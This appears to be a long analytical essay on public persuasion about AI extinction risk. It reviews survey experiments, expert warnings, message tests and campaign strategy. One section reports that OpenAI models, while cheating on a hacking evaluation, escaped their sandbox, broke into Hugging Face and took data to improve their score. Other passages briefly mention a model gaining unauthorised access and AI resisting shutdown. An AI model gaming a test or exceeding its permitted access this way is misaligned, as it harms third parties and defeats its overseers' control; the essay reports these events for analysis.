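The first row, which measures capability doubt almost directly, moved by only 0.2. The last row, which measures doubt that intelligence gives power, moved by 0.3. The long essays therefore barely shifted beliefs about what AI would become, even though 70% of participants read them to the end. The table doesn't separate the placebo readers from the rest, which may hide part of the effect.

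Alexander's readers were unusual, since 60% already knew the debate fairly well and most presumably liked his writing. A commenter wondered whether the result would hold for an experimenter "less beloved". The essays also argued for every step of the case at once. Alexander found no sign that essays that spent longer on one step changed readers' answers about that step more, and he suggested that people who became more worried overall may simply have raised all their answers. If so, researchers won't learn much even from a separate question about capability unless they also vary which part of the argument people read.

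Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning about several of the doubts in this report. Before the reading, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Only 27% thought existing methods could produce general intelligence, defined in the survey as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

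Each person then read one of four passages and rated the same statements again. One was by Stuart Russell on giving AI the right goals, and another came from a famous warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies. The third was Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid, emotional account of rapid progress in the near future. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, served as the control because it didn't mention general intelligence or extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and Aschenbrenner's account raised it no more than the WIRED article did.

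Field reads this as a sign that experts have firm worldviews and may get defensive. That may be right, but the study was too small to show it. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. If individual changes typically varied by about one point on the five-point scale, the average difference between two passages would have to be around 0.85 points for the study to have a good chance of detecting it, which would be a very large effect for five minutes' reading.

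The experts' written comments are more informative about doubts over AI capabilities. Several objected to drawing conclusions from a trend line. One wrote that anybody scientifically minded knows you can't extrapolate from a graph, "otherwise I would be a very rich man investing in the stock market". These objections are a bad sign for communicators who rely on METR's chart, at least with a technical audience.

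*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. The study analysed answers from 815 Americans before and after they read a packet of articles. Some packets used phrases such as "how they think", and others described the same systems without them. The wording made little or no difference to their answers.

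To check that a single session could change views at all, the researchers gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts about catastrophic risks. The 97 people who passed its comprehension test became much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make AI safe. The data fit a change about 147,000 times better than no change for the question about society and 37 times better for the one about safety testing (these ratios are Bayes factors).

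For answers about whether AI would replace human workers, the data fitted no change seven times better than a change. This measure combined six questions, two of them about whether AI would be as good as human doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years. It also covered whether people would want an AI doctor or teacher, so it isn't a clean test of beliefs about ability. But the result fits Alexander's results, in which people became more worried without expecting AI to be much more capable. The result on whether humans would lose control of AI was inconclusive.

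The safety-testing result is less solid than its Bayes factor suggests. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and everyone got the two sets in the same order. If the second set happened to invite gloomier answers, views would seem to have shifted even if they hadn't. Another 718 people answered the same two sets before and after reading neutral packets. The researchers could have used them as a control, but compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers. The question about society was the same both times, so this problem doesn't affect it.

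To test the "not yet" doubt another way, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no forecast. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that nearer dates generally didn't make people more concerned about losing jobs. Taken together, the groups that read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the group that didn't, but they were no more or less supportive of any policy.

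The forecasts also barely changed people's estimates of when automation would arrive. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 version significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because it was the most believable. The experiment concerned work rather than extinction, but it suggests that announcing an early date may not sway doubters. However, Menon and Zhang tested only a forecast attributed to experts, without a demonstration, a track record or a reply to people's reasons for doubting it.

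### Effects that last

| Study | People | Control group | Same people asked before and after | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | over 3,000 | Placebo essay | About half | After a month |
| AI Impacts, main round | 500 | Argument about music | Yes | None |
| Existential Risk Observatory, both studies | 850 | None | Yes | None |
| Wilson | 100 | None | No | None |
| Field | 111, of whom 87 finished the reading | WIRED article | Yes | None |
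| UC Merced | 2,440 | No forecast | No | None |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | None | Yes | None |
| Hou and colleagues, Doomsday packet | 97 | None used | Yes | None |

Only Alexander followed up with his participants. After a month, about two thirds of the effect remained, and readers of each AI essay were still more concerned than readers of the placebo. However, more than a third of the original participants didn't return, and those who did may have been the ones who found the subject interesting.

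He had also skipped the first survey for half of his participants, in case answering once affected the second answer. Their final answers were similar to everyone else's, which suggests that remembering an earlier answer doesn't much distort the results of other studies that asked the same question twice.

Two thirds may be optimistic for a general audience. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a large experiment on political opinions, found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to a chatbot remained a month later. If AI Impacts' 1.3 points faded at that rate, about half a point would be left after a month.

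Studies of lasting change also need a control group at the follow-up, because opinion about AI is changing even without an experiment. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports answers to its list question from people who were shown nothing first. The share who named AI among three possible causes of extinction rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The group warns that the measure is rough and that some participants clearly don't take the question seriously. Even so, without a control group, a researcher who showed people a video in early 2026 and questioned them again that autumn could have mistaken the effect of alarming summer news for a lasting effect of the video.

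### Testing an answer to capability doubt

None of these studies selected people who doubt AI's capability, gave some of them an answer to that doubt, and measured whether the doubt shrank. Alexander and Field asked suitable questions but used texts that argued for several claims at once or for a different claim. Menon and Zhang varied a claim about timing but not the reasons for it. Message tests such as *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which compared themes including jobs, children and extinction, show which subjects people respond to. But people can respond strongly to a subject without changing their view of what AI can do.

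In a proper test, researchers would first ask a large sample how likely AI is ever to outdo experts at nearly all mental work, then ask those who give a low figure why they doubt it. Their reasons matter because someone who thinks AI only predicts words needs a different answer from someone who expects funding for AI to run out. About a week later, so that the first survey was no longer fresh in their minds, the researchers would randomly assign each doubter to read one of three texts of equal length: a reply to their own reason, an argument that powerful AI would have bad aims, or a neutral article about AI.

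Everyone would then answer separate questions about how capable AI will become, whether a hostile AI of that kind could overpower people, how likely disaster would be if one existed, and how large the overall risk is. The argument about aims is as important as the neutral article. Both persuasive texts have an obvious purpose, so readers who want to please the researcher should raise their answers about equally after either one. If people change their predictions of what AI will be able to do only after reading the reply to their own doubt, a wish to please the researcher probably isn't the reason.

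If people who doubt AI's power estimate the overall risk by multiplying the probability that AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous by the probability that its aims are harmful, the argument about aims should hardly change their estimate, while a successful reply to their doubt could raise it several times over. If the argument about aims raises their estimate just as much, either they aren't multiplying probabilities or capability wasn't their real objection.

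Such an experiment would need far more people than most of those in the table. If answers vary with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, researchers would need about 565 people per text, or 1,700 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two texts at the usual 5% significance level. If 40% of the effect remained after a month, the difference would be two points, and detecting it would take about 3,500 people per text, before allowing for dropouts. Using each person's first answer as a baseline could roughly halve these numbers if first and second answers are closely related. An experiment of this size is expensive for a volunteer group but feasible for a university, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people.

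One of the questions should be a forecast that can be checked later. The Forecasting Research Institute has already asked the public when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, and researchers could ask their readers the same question and score the answers once the outcome is known. An honest communicator would want to know if a text made people more worried but less accurate.

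The researchers could also add a fourth text, the best available case that AI progress is about to stall, and give it to people who expect AI to become very powerful. AI Impacts' first poll suggests that a few lines of counterargument can reverse an effect. If this text moved them as far as the case against a stall moved doubters, the most likely explanation would be that people lean towards whatever they read last.

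## Whether expert warnings or real incidents persuade more

Few people can judge how fast AI is improving or whether a model could outwit the people who made it, but they can ask who believes it could and whether those people are in a position to know. Many communicators therefore cite experts' warnings. ControlAI, for example, cites the signatories of the 2023 statement when it lobbies politicians. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's computers, so communicators can now cite a real incident too.

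### Deciding by who believes it

It is sensible to trust experts on a question you can't study yourself, as a patient trusts a radiologist to read a scan. Trusting them works best when they know the subject, agree with one another, gain nothing from a particular answer and find out when they are wrong. AI researchers know their subject, but they disagree about the risk of human extinction, and none of them has a record of predicting it.

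The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. They think these forecasts overestimate today's technology and underestimate how complicated the real world is. This is compatible with the median estimate of 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, because someone can see a small chance of eventual extinction and still deny that it is imminent. But telling listeners that "the experts are worried" gives them a reason to look for experts who disagree.

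SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes several warnings that insiders issued within a few days in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the first stage of training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for deliberately slower progress. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed it.

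Other prominent people disagreed, so people who defer to authority could find support for either view. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called Terminator scenarios a distraction from real issues. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and later called such fears a hoax.

### The charge that warnings are marketing

A chief executive who says that AI may one day overpower humanity is also telling investors that the company's product will be extremely powerful. Investors who are convinced will pay more for the shares. Warnings can also help an established company by encouraging rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Many people are open to the suspicion that these warnings are self-interested, since 74% of respondents to the September Quinnipiac University Poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

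The warnings seem to work badly as advertising to customers. In an Opinium poll reported in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, almost one in four British adults, and about a third of those aged 18 to 34, said the warnings had led them to use AI less or stop using it. These are self-reports, and some may be exaggerated. The result also doesn't refute the charge that the warnings are advertising, because that charge is mainly about investors, who might be pleased to hear that a product frightens people.

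Amodei's call for a slower pace is harder to explain as marketing, because a slowdown would delay his own company's products. A cynic can answer that a company near the front of a race gains if everybody slows down, and that his company loses nothing by his essay until somebody acts on it.

Communicators usually reply by citing people who have less to gain. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are university professors whose income doesn't depend on the price of AI shares. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected refusing to cost him shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former staff keep their shares.

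Hubinger kept his job, so he still has a financial interest in Anthropic. But he wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to find one, a statement that seems unlikely to attract investors.

These examples are good evidence that at least some of the warnings are sincere. According to SmarterArticles, about half of the people in Politico's September poll said that the AI leaders who issued warnings believed them. Only 24% of Quinnipiac's respondents had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. If both polls describe the public accurately, at least a quarter of Americans think these leaders mean what they say but don't trust them.

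### Sincere but mistaken

Kokotajlo's refusal shows how strongly he held his view, but a sceptic who thinks AI insiders have persuaded each other of a fantasy can accept that without changing their mind. People have given up a great deal for false beliefs. In 1844, some followers of the American preacher William Miller gave away their property before the day they expected Christ to return.

The sceptic's suspicion deserves to be taken seriously, partly because people who expect AI to become very powerful are more likely to work on it. If, for example, a fifth of all AI researchers are seriously worried about extinction, and worried researchers are four times as likely as the others to join a company's safety team, half of that team will be worried even if nobody learned anything alarming after joining. Insiders also read the same essays and talk to one another, so a hundred worried signatories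 are much weaker evidence than a hundred people who reached the same conclusion separately.

Citing professors avoids the financial motive, but professors can still be wrong for the same reasons as anyone else, as Hinton was about radiologists.

Insiders use models months before the public does, so they are well placed to report what the newest ones can do. They have much less of an advantage in predicting what models will be able to do in ten years, or whether such a model could defeat humanity. The September warnings were mostly about the future. When the BBC asked Coxon for a timeline, he gave two years as the worst case, and six months to a year in one scenario involving swarms of AI agents. Hubinger's main point was that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence safe goals. He assumed superintelligence was coming, so a capability doubter could accept everything he wrote about safety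 and still think the problem would never arise.

The charge that experts are mistaken therefore needs a different answer from the charge that they are dishonest. An insider's salary is irrelevant to the first charge, but evidence that the doubter can examine would help answer it, such as a measured trend or a description of what an unreleased model did.

### The expert argument in AI Impacts' poll

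Communicators cite expert opinion constantly, yet it came last in AI Impacts' 2024 poll, behind even the irrelevant argument about music.

A reader of the results offered the explanation that the argument's text implied experts put the chance at around 5%, and many participants had started higher. Across the poll, the median starting estimate was 11% and the average was 24%. Someone who starts at 24%, learns that experts say 5% and lowers their answer to 15% has been persuaded by experts who are less worried than they were.

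If this is right, the argument should have raised the answers of people who started below 5% and lowered those of people who started above it. AI Impacts published the individual answers, so anyone could check this, but only roughly, because only about 45 people read the argument. With so few, the argument might also have come last by chance. Some participants may also have distrusted experts, or felt that a list of worried people gave them no new reason to worry. The same reader suggested naming people with more extreme views, such as Hinton, Bengio and Musk, and using the sceptic Yann LeCun as a comparison.

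Hubinger's "more than ten per cent" would sound alarming to a doubter who had assumed a chance of one in a thousand, but reassuring to someone who already thinks extinction probable. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, so a higher figure from an expert probably wouldn't be enough to make AI a priority for most of that 27%.

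### Whether the September warnings changed opinion

To measure the effect of the warnings, a pollster would have had to ask the same question shortly before 8 September and again soon after. The Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times comes closest. In August, 36% of Americans said AI was having a negative effect on society, and by 20 September 39% did, the highest since the question began in March. Each poll has a margin of error of about three points, so the margin on the difference is about four, and the rise could be chance. The question was also about AI's effect on society now, which people could answer without thinking about extinction.

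The Quinnipiac University Poll asked a similar question over a longer period. In late September, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The OpenAI incident and the resignations both happened between the two polls, so neither seems to have had much effect on this expectation.

SmarterArticles claims that the September week "did move the numbers", citing a Politico poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But Public First ran that poll after the warnings had begun, and there is no earlier result for the same question to compare it with.

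In April 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 US adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern has since risen from 42% to 61% among liberals and gone from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Those changes span three years of news, and much of the liberal rise probably came before the September warnings, because Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) found a similar split in June. Between 2023 and June 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans.

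YouGov reported growing worry in September, in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Even a clear rise that month would have several possible causes, since employees resigned, chief executives called for a slowdown, two members of Congress proposed a ban on superintelligence, and the president attacked the whole idea.

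It is just as uncertain whether the warnings changed people's behaviour. SmarterArticles argues that people's beliefs changed but their behaviour didn't. Its main evidence is a London march of about 300 people and a Gallup survey of national worries that didn't list AI. The march took place in February and the survey in March, so neither can show how people responded to warnings in September. The British poll on AI use is more relevant, but it relies on people's own accounts of what they did and why.

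### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an unusually automated attacker had broken into some of its systems. The company had already reported the break-in to the police. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack.

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) explains that the models were cheating on a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI was running the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated. The models found a way out to the internet, worked out that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, broke in, and took information that helped them get a better score. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it later admitted that this was inadequate practice, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims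 responsibility for the Hugging Face hack*.

The damage was limited. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI models escape Sandbox, hack Hugging Face during security test* reports that Hugging Face repaired the weaknesses and rebuilt the affected systems. Accounts differ on how well people handled the attack. The Decoder describes security teams at both companies spotting and stopping it at the same time. Booth points out that the agents worked over a weekend, which suggests they had been loose for some time before OpenAI stepped in. When he wrote, OpenAI had not published how long they ran or what instructions they had.

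There were other incidents like it. The day before OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, it revealed that it had shut down another internal system after it escaped its sandbox. An employee told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while". In April, Anthropic had disclosed that a version of its Mythos model gained access it wasn't supposed to have. A researcher found out when the model emailed them during lunch in a park.

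Marketing is a less plausible explanation for this incident than for a warning. A sceptic might still suspect it, because OpenAI was in effect announcing that its models were formidable hackers. But Hugging Face reported the attack first, without knowing who was behind it, and had no reason to advertise OpenAI's products.

### Engagious's dial tests

The polling firm Engagious happened to be testing messages about AI risk that summer, using dial tests, which are focus groups in which people turn a dial to rate a message as they hear it. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

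Engagious expected a script to work best if it began with problems people already cared about, used the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turned to regulation. In the first round, the script's case for taking catastrophe seriously rested on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Both groups supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

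For the second round, Engagious left out the three executives and described the Hugging Face incident in simple terms. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants had previously treated catastrophic risks as conjecture or scaremongering, and now found them plausible. Engagious had not expected to need an example of actual harm.

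The result is consistent with the problem of relying on authority. People who think executives are lying or mistaken can dismiss their predictions, but would find it much harder to dismiss a break-in that the victim reported to the police.

But Engagious changed other things at the same time. The second script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. Participants responded by bringing up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *Maximum Overdrive* and episodes of *Star Trek*, and Engagious thinks the script's wording may have prompted this. Admitting that an idea sounds like a film could make a speaker seem more honest, or help listeners picture something they had found hard to imagine. Either could make the risk more plausible, even if the script cited no real incident. Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants didn't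 believe about themselves, with the claim that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. That better start may have made participants more receptive to the rest of the script.

The two rounds don't show how much each of these changes mattered. To find out, Engagious would have needed to test four scripts, using either the executives or the incident, each with and without the remark about science fiction, and to assign people to them at random. Focus groups are also too small to estimate how the public would respond, and participants hear one another's reactions, so one horrified person can affect the whole room. Engagious's summary gives no dial scores or number of participants, so readers cannot check whether "sizable" is accurate.

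The comparison is also a narrow test of authority, because all three authorities ran AI companies and are therefore the experts most easily accused of marketing. A professor, an employee who had resigned, or someone conservatives already trusted might have done better. Engagious didn't test a messenger like Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump who has called for federal action on AI, according to The Straits Times.

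Conservatives resisted the first script, but many on the right still seem to take the danger seriously. The breakdown of Politico's poll in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) implies that 61% of voters on the right saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with 72% on the left. In the August groups, conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation, though they preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that regulation would work, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators.

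Engagious also tested an optimistic script that argued against regulation. Participants didn't believe its claims that AI would bring rapid gains in health, food production and the economy. They may have doubted AI's capabilities, and someone who thinks AI won't cure diseases may think, for the same reason, that it won't end the world.

### What an incident proves

The title of Simon Willison's account, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), captures the story's appeal. An incident proves that something can happen. Like AISI's test that month, the break-in is a clear counterexample to the belief that AI only does what its makers intend.

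Some experts drew a more modest lesson. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge said that the sandbox evidently wasn't secure enough. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit safety in nuclear plants, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that this one was never truly sealed, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. They may well be right, but a weak sandbox explains only how the models got out, not how they then broke into a second company, whose defences were meant to keep out real criminals.

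The incident doesn't show that AI wanted power. OpenAI wrote that the models went to extreme lengths for "a fairly narrow testing goal", which people had given them. Nor does it show that a future system could cause extinction. People noticed the attack, stopped it and repaired the damage. A communicator who uses the incident to warn of catastrophe still has to argue that later models will be far more capable and that defences won't keep up. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asked what we should expect of much more powerful models if this one couldn't be contained. His question assumes that much more powerful models are coming, which capability doubters deny.

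How much the incident should change such a person's mind depends on what they doubted. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that AI will ever become powerful enough to threaten humanity, and that a break-in like this by mid-2026 was twice as likely if AI is on that path as if it isn't. Their estimate should then rise to about 18%. That is a real change, but moving to near certainty would mean treating a break-in at one company as proof that AI could defeat everyone. The factor of two is made up for illustration, and a sceptic who always expected AI to become good at hacking could reasonably choose a smaller one.

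Communicators who rely on incidents also depend on companies to disclose them. California and New York require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but according to Booth, this covers only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face incident. A year without reported incidents would therefore be weak evidence that AI had become safer or less capable.

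## The dispute over leading with extinction or with present harms

Engagious's script started with jobs, data centres and harm to children, and turned to catastrophe later. Campaigners disagree about whether that is the right order. Some want to begin with harms that are already visible, because people can worry about losing a job without believing in superintelligence. Others think that anyone who believes AI could kill everyone should say so at once. They argue that people who join for other reasons don't go on to worry about extinction, and that listeners distrust a speaker who seems to be holding something back.

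### The case for starting with present harms

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (November 2025), Philip Trippenbach and three co-authors give psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail to move people. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they cling to what they already believe. People underestimate exponential growth, which makes scenarios of rapidly improving AI feel unrealistic. They also pay most attention to things they can relate to their own lives, such as jobs and children, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

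Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no experiments showing these effects with AI. One of their examples, the 1983 nuclear war film *The Day After*, also complicates the point about death. They say the film succeeded in changing opinion, and explain that its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima and in many cases remembered the Second World War. If so, people can face a message about mass death when the danger seems real to them. Warnings about AI may fail mainly because listeners don't believe AI could cause mass death.

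The political argument for starting with present harms is that rules written for ordinary problems, such as compulsory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, can also guard against extreme ones. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology founder, offers Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. After Molly Russell died, her father spoke out about the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had been pushing. The law that followed covers far more than that, and the government later extended it to AI chatbots. But each extension dealt with harm to people online, and limiting how powerful AI may become would be a much bigger step. Trippenbach and his co-authors warn that campaigns on present harms might achieve only age limits for chatbots.

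People who worry about AI's present harms can also worry about its future dangers. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that people have economic and social worries now, but "it doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. Polls from 2026 support his view, with many Americans expressing both kinds of worry.

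### A test of 18 messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans online and weighted the results to resemble the population. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and the least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times.

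Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by the three about children, which did about equally well. Those about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. People more often picked the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last overall. According to the paper's abstract, it was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

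This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly, but it measures only relative preference. If all 18 messages made people more willing to sign a petition, the ones that helped least would still rank last. The test had no control group that saw no messages, so it can't show whether a message about extinction motivates people, has no effect or discourages them. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme. One badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the whole mental health score, and poor wording could have done the same to the extinction score.

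A test of people's readiness to act also doesn't measure what they believe. Someone might prefer a message about jobs because they think AI will never be powerful enough to kill everyone, or because they fear it will be but can't see how a petition would help. The result doesn't distinguish between these reasons, though only the first involves doubt about AI's capabilities.

All four co-authors work in or near campaigning. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to turn public worry about AI into political pressure, one is at the campaign agency Blue State, and one is at the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They wanted to know what would mobilise people, so they measured that. They say warnings about extinction had moved them personally, so the result wasn't simply what they wanted to hear.

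Extinction also came last in a British trial, but the other harms ranked differently. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults in March 2026 to read about different harms, then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored highest on the resulting index, at 100, while jobs scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Across all groups, more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab set out to help campaigners close a "mobilization gap" between concern and action.

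The jobs theme may have done worse in Britain because people can worry about jobs without expecting politics to fix the problem. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility. The environment wasn't among the six American themes, so it's unknown whether it would have beaten jobs there too.

The essay adds that PauseAI's biggest protest drew about 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is weak because signing a petition takes a minute and marching takes most of a day. A more important difference may be that the townspeople had a goal they could achieve.

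The essay is less reliable on trends. It cites Seismic as finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and his co-authors, who also draw on Seismic's research, describe such concern as steady at around 60%. The two figures presumably come from different questions. The polls of autumn 2026 don't suggest that the public had stopped worrying.

### The two audiences

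Seismic had already run a separate survey in June 2025 to find the people most likely to act, covering about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents placed themselves between opposing statements on 15 sliders, and a statistical program sorted them into 20 groups with similar answers. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of these groups to campaigners.

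"Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, are educated, politically active and enthusiastic users of AI. They are twice as likely as average to say AI could soon do almost everything in their job. "World Guardians", about 31 million people, are older, better off and socially progressive. They feel fairly safe in their own jobs but worry about future generations, and 60% of them think there is too little regulation.

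People who expect AI to take over nearly all of their work are unlikely to doubt that it is capable, so the first group probably contains few firm doubters. Concentrating on that group is sensible for building a movement, but campaigners would learn little from it about answering doubters. The message test was a different survey, so it doesn't show which messages work best on either group.

### The case for speaking plainly

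Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argues the opposite. He thinks that many people who fear superintelligence talk about more respectable dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, because they expect their real worry to sound mad. In his view, this wastes the listener's attention on a lesser problem. It can also make the speaker seem evasive, because people notice when someone's stated worry doesn't fit their behaviour. Listeners also learn to see an idea as shameful when the speaker seems ashamed of it.

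Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that an even milder bill might have become law. Soares concluded that politicians had seen the bill as ordinary red tape on an ordinary industry, since nobody who expected everyone to die would respond by asking for a yearly report. He admits that both he and the drafter took the veto as support for what they already thought.

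Soares also describes a dinner with an elected official at which the other guests mentioned only the risk that AI might help Iranians develop nuclear material. The official replied that their own fear was superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares got a similarly receptive response when he sought endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of about seven national security professionals he approached, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

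These stories show that some influential people will listen to a blunt warning, but not how many. Soares acknowledges that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and that few of the celebrities he emailed replied. People who agree to read a book with that title are also unlikely to think its subject absurd. His evidence is about officials and experts, while the message tests are about the general public, so both could be accurate for their own audiences. Dozens of British lawmakers, for instance, have signed a ControlAI statement that includes the word "extinction".

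Several people who replied to Soares shared his worry but not his conclusions. One thought a tougher SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and so even less likely to pass, and couldn't see who would have switched to supporting it. Soares answered that he had wanted a different bill, one focused on extinction. He recalled thinking at the time that it would be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he acknowledged that this memory might be hindsight.

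The same critic thought that politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares replied that staff in Washington were already surprisingly receptive when he began meeting them in summer 2023, and that stories of AI cheating or resisting shutdown had helped at least as much as better models. If the critic is right, politicians' doubts about AI's power weakened because they saw it improve, and speakers' courage made little difference.

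Senator Ted Cruz's response shows how hard it is to tell whether bluntness works. In January 2025 he asked Elon Musk on a podcast, rather dismissively, how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity. Soares took even that as a good sign, because Cruz was at least thinking about it. In September 2026, within about two days of Jacob Coxon's warning, Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", according to Fortune (2026). Coxon had been blunt, as Soares recommends, but he was also an insider who had just resigned, and he spoke less than two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Any of these could have influenced Cruz.

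Soares wants people to state politely whatever they believe, which doesn't require exaggerating. One reader who rejects the claim that everyone will die still endorsed this advice. Soares also criticises people who think the danger is large but ask listeners to care "even if" the chance is tiny. Another reader pointed out that this fails because people often hear that some very unlikely disaster deserves their attention, and they have learned to ignore such claims.

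### Whether people recruited on other issues come round

Communicators who start with present harms usually assume that support will carry over to concern about extinction. They expect that someone who joins a campaign to protect jobs, for example, will meet people who worry about extinction and eventually share their worry. A former PauseAI organiser, replying to Soares, described once believing this and compared it to people who go vegan for the environment and later come to care about animals.

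After about a year at PauseAI, the organiser gave up the idea. The administrators of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material and "literally got zero uptake". Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The organiser now thinks every action should put extinction first. For example, when PauseAI protested that Google DeepMind had broken safety commitments it made at a summit in Seoul, the signs and speeches all gave extinction as a major reason to care.

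This account is one person's experience, and it doesn't quite test the theory, because the artists never joined and nobody learned whether they would have changed their minds. It is better evidence that a group known for warning about extinction has trouble recruiting people on other issues. A union or an artists' association might have done better with the same material.

PauseAI Australia, by contrast, does attract people with other grievances, and one director estimates that they make up about half of those who join. According to the discussion under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, its volunteers keep their message to politicians on extinction and steer questions about subjects such as data centres back to it. The director doesn't say how many of these members later come to worry about extinction, and the dispute depends on that figure.

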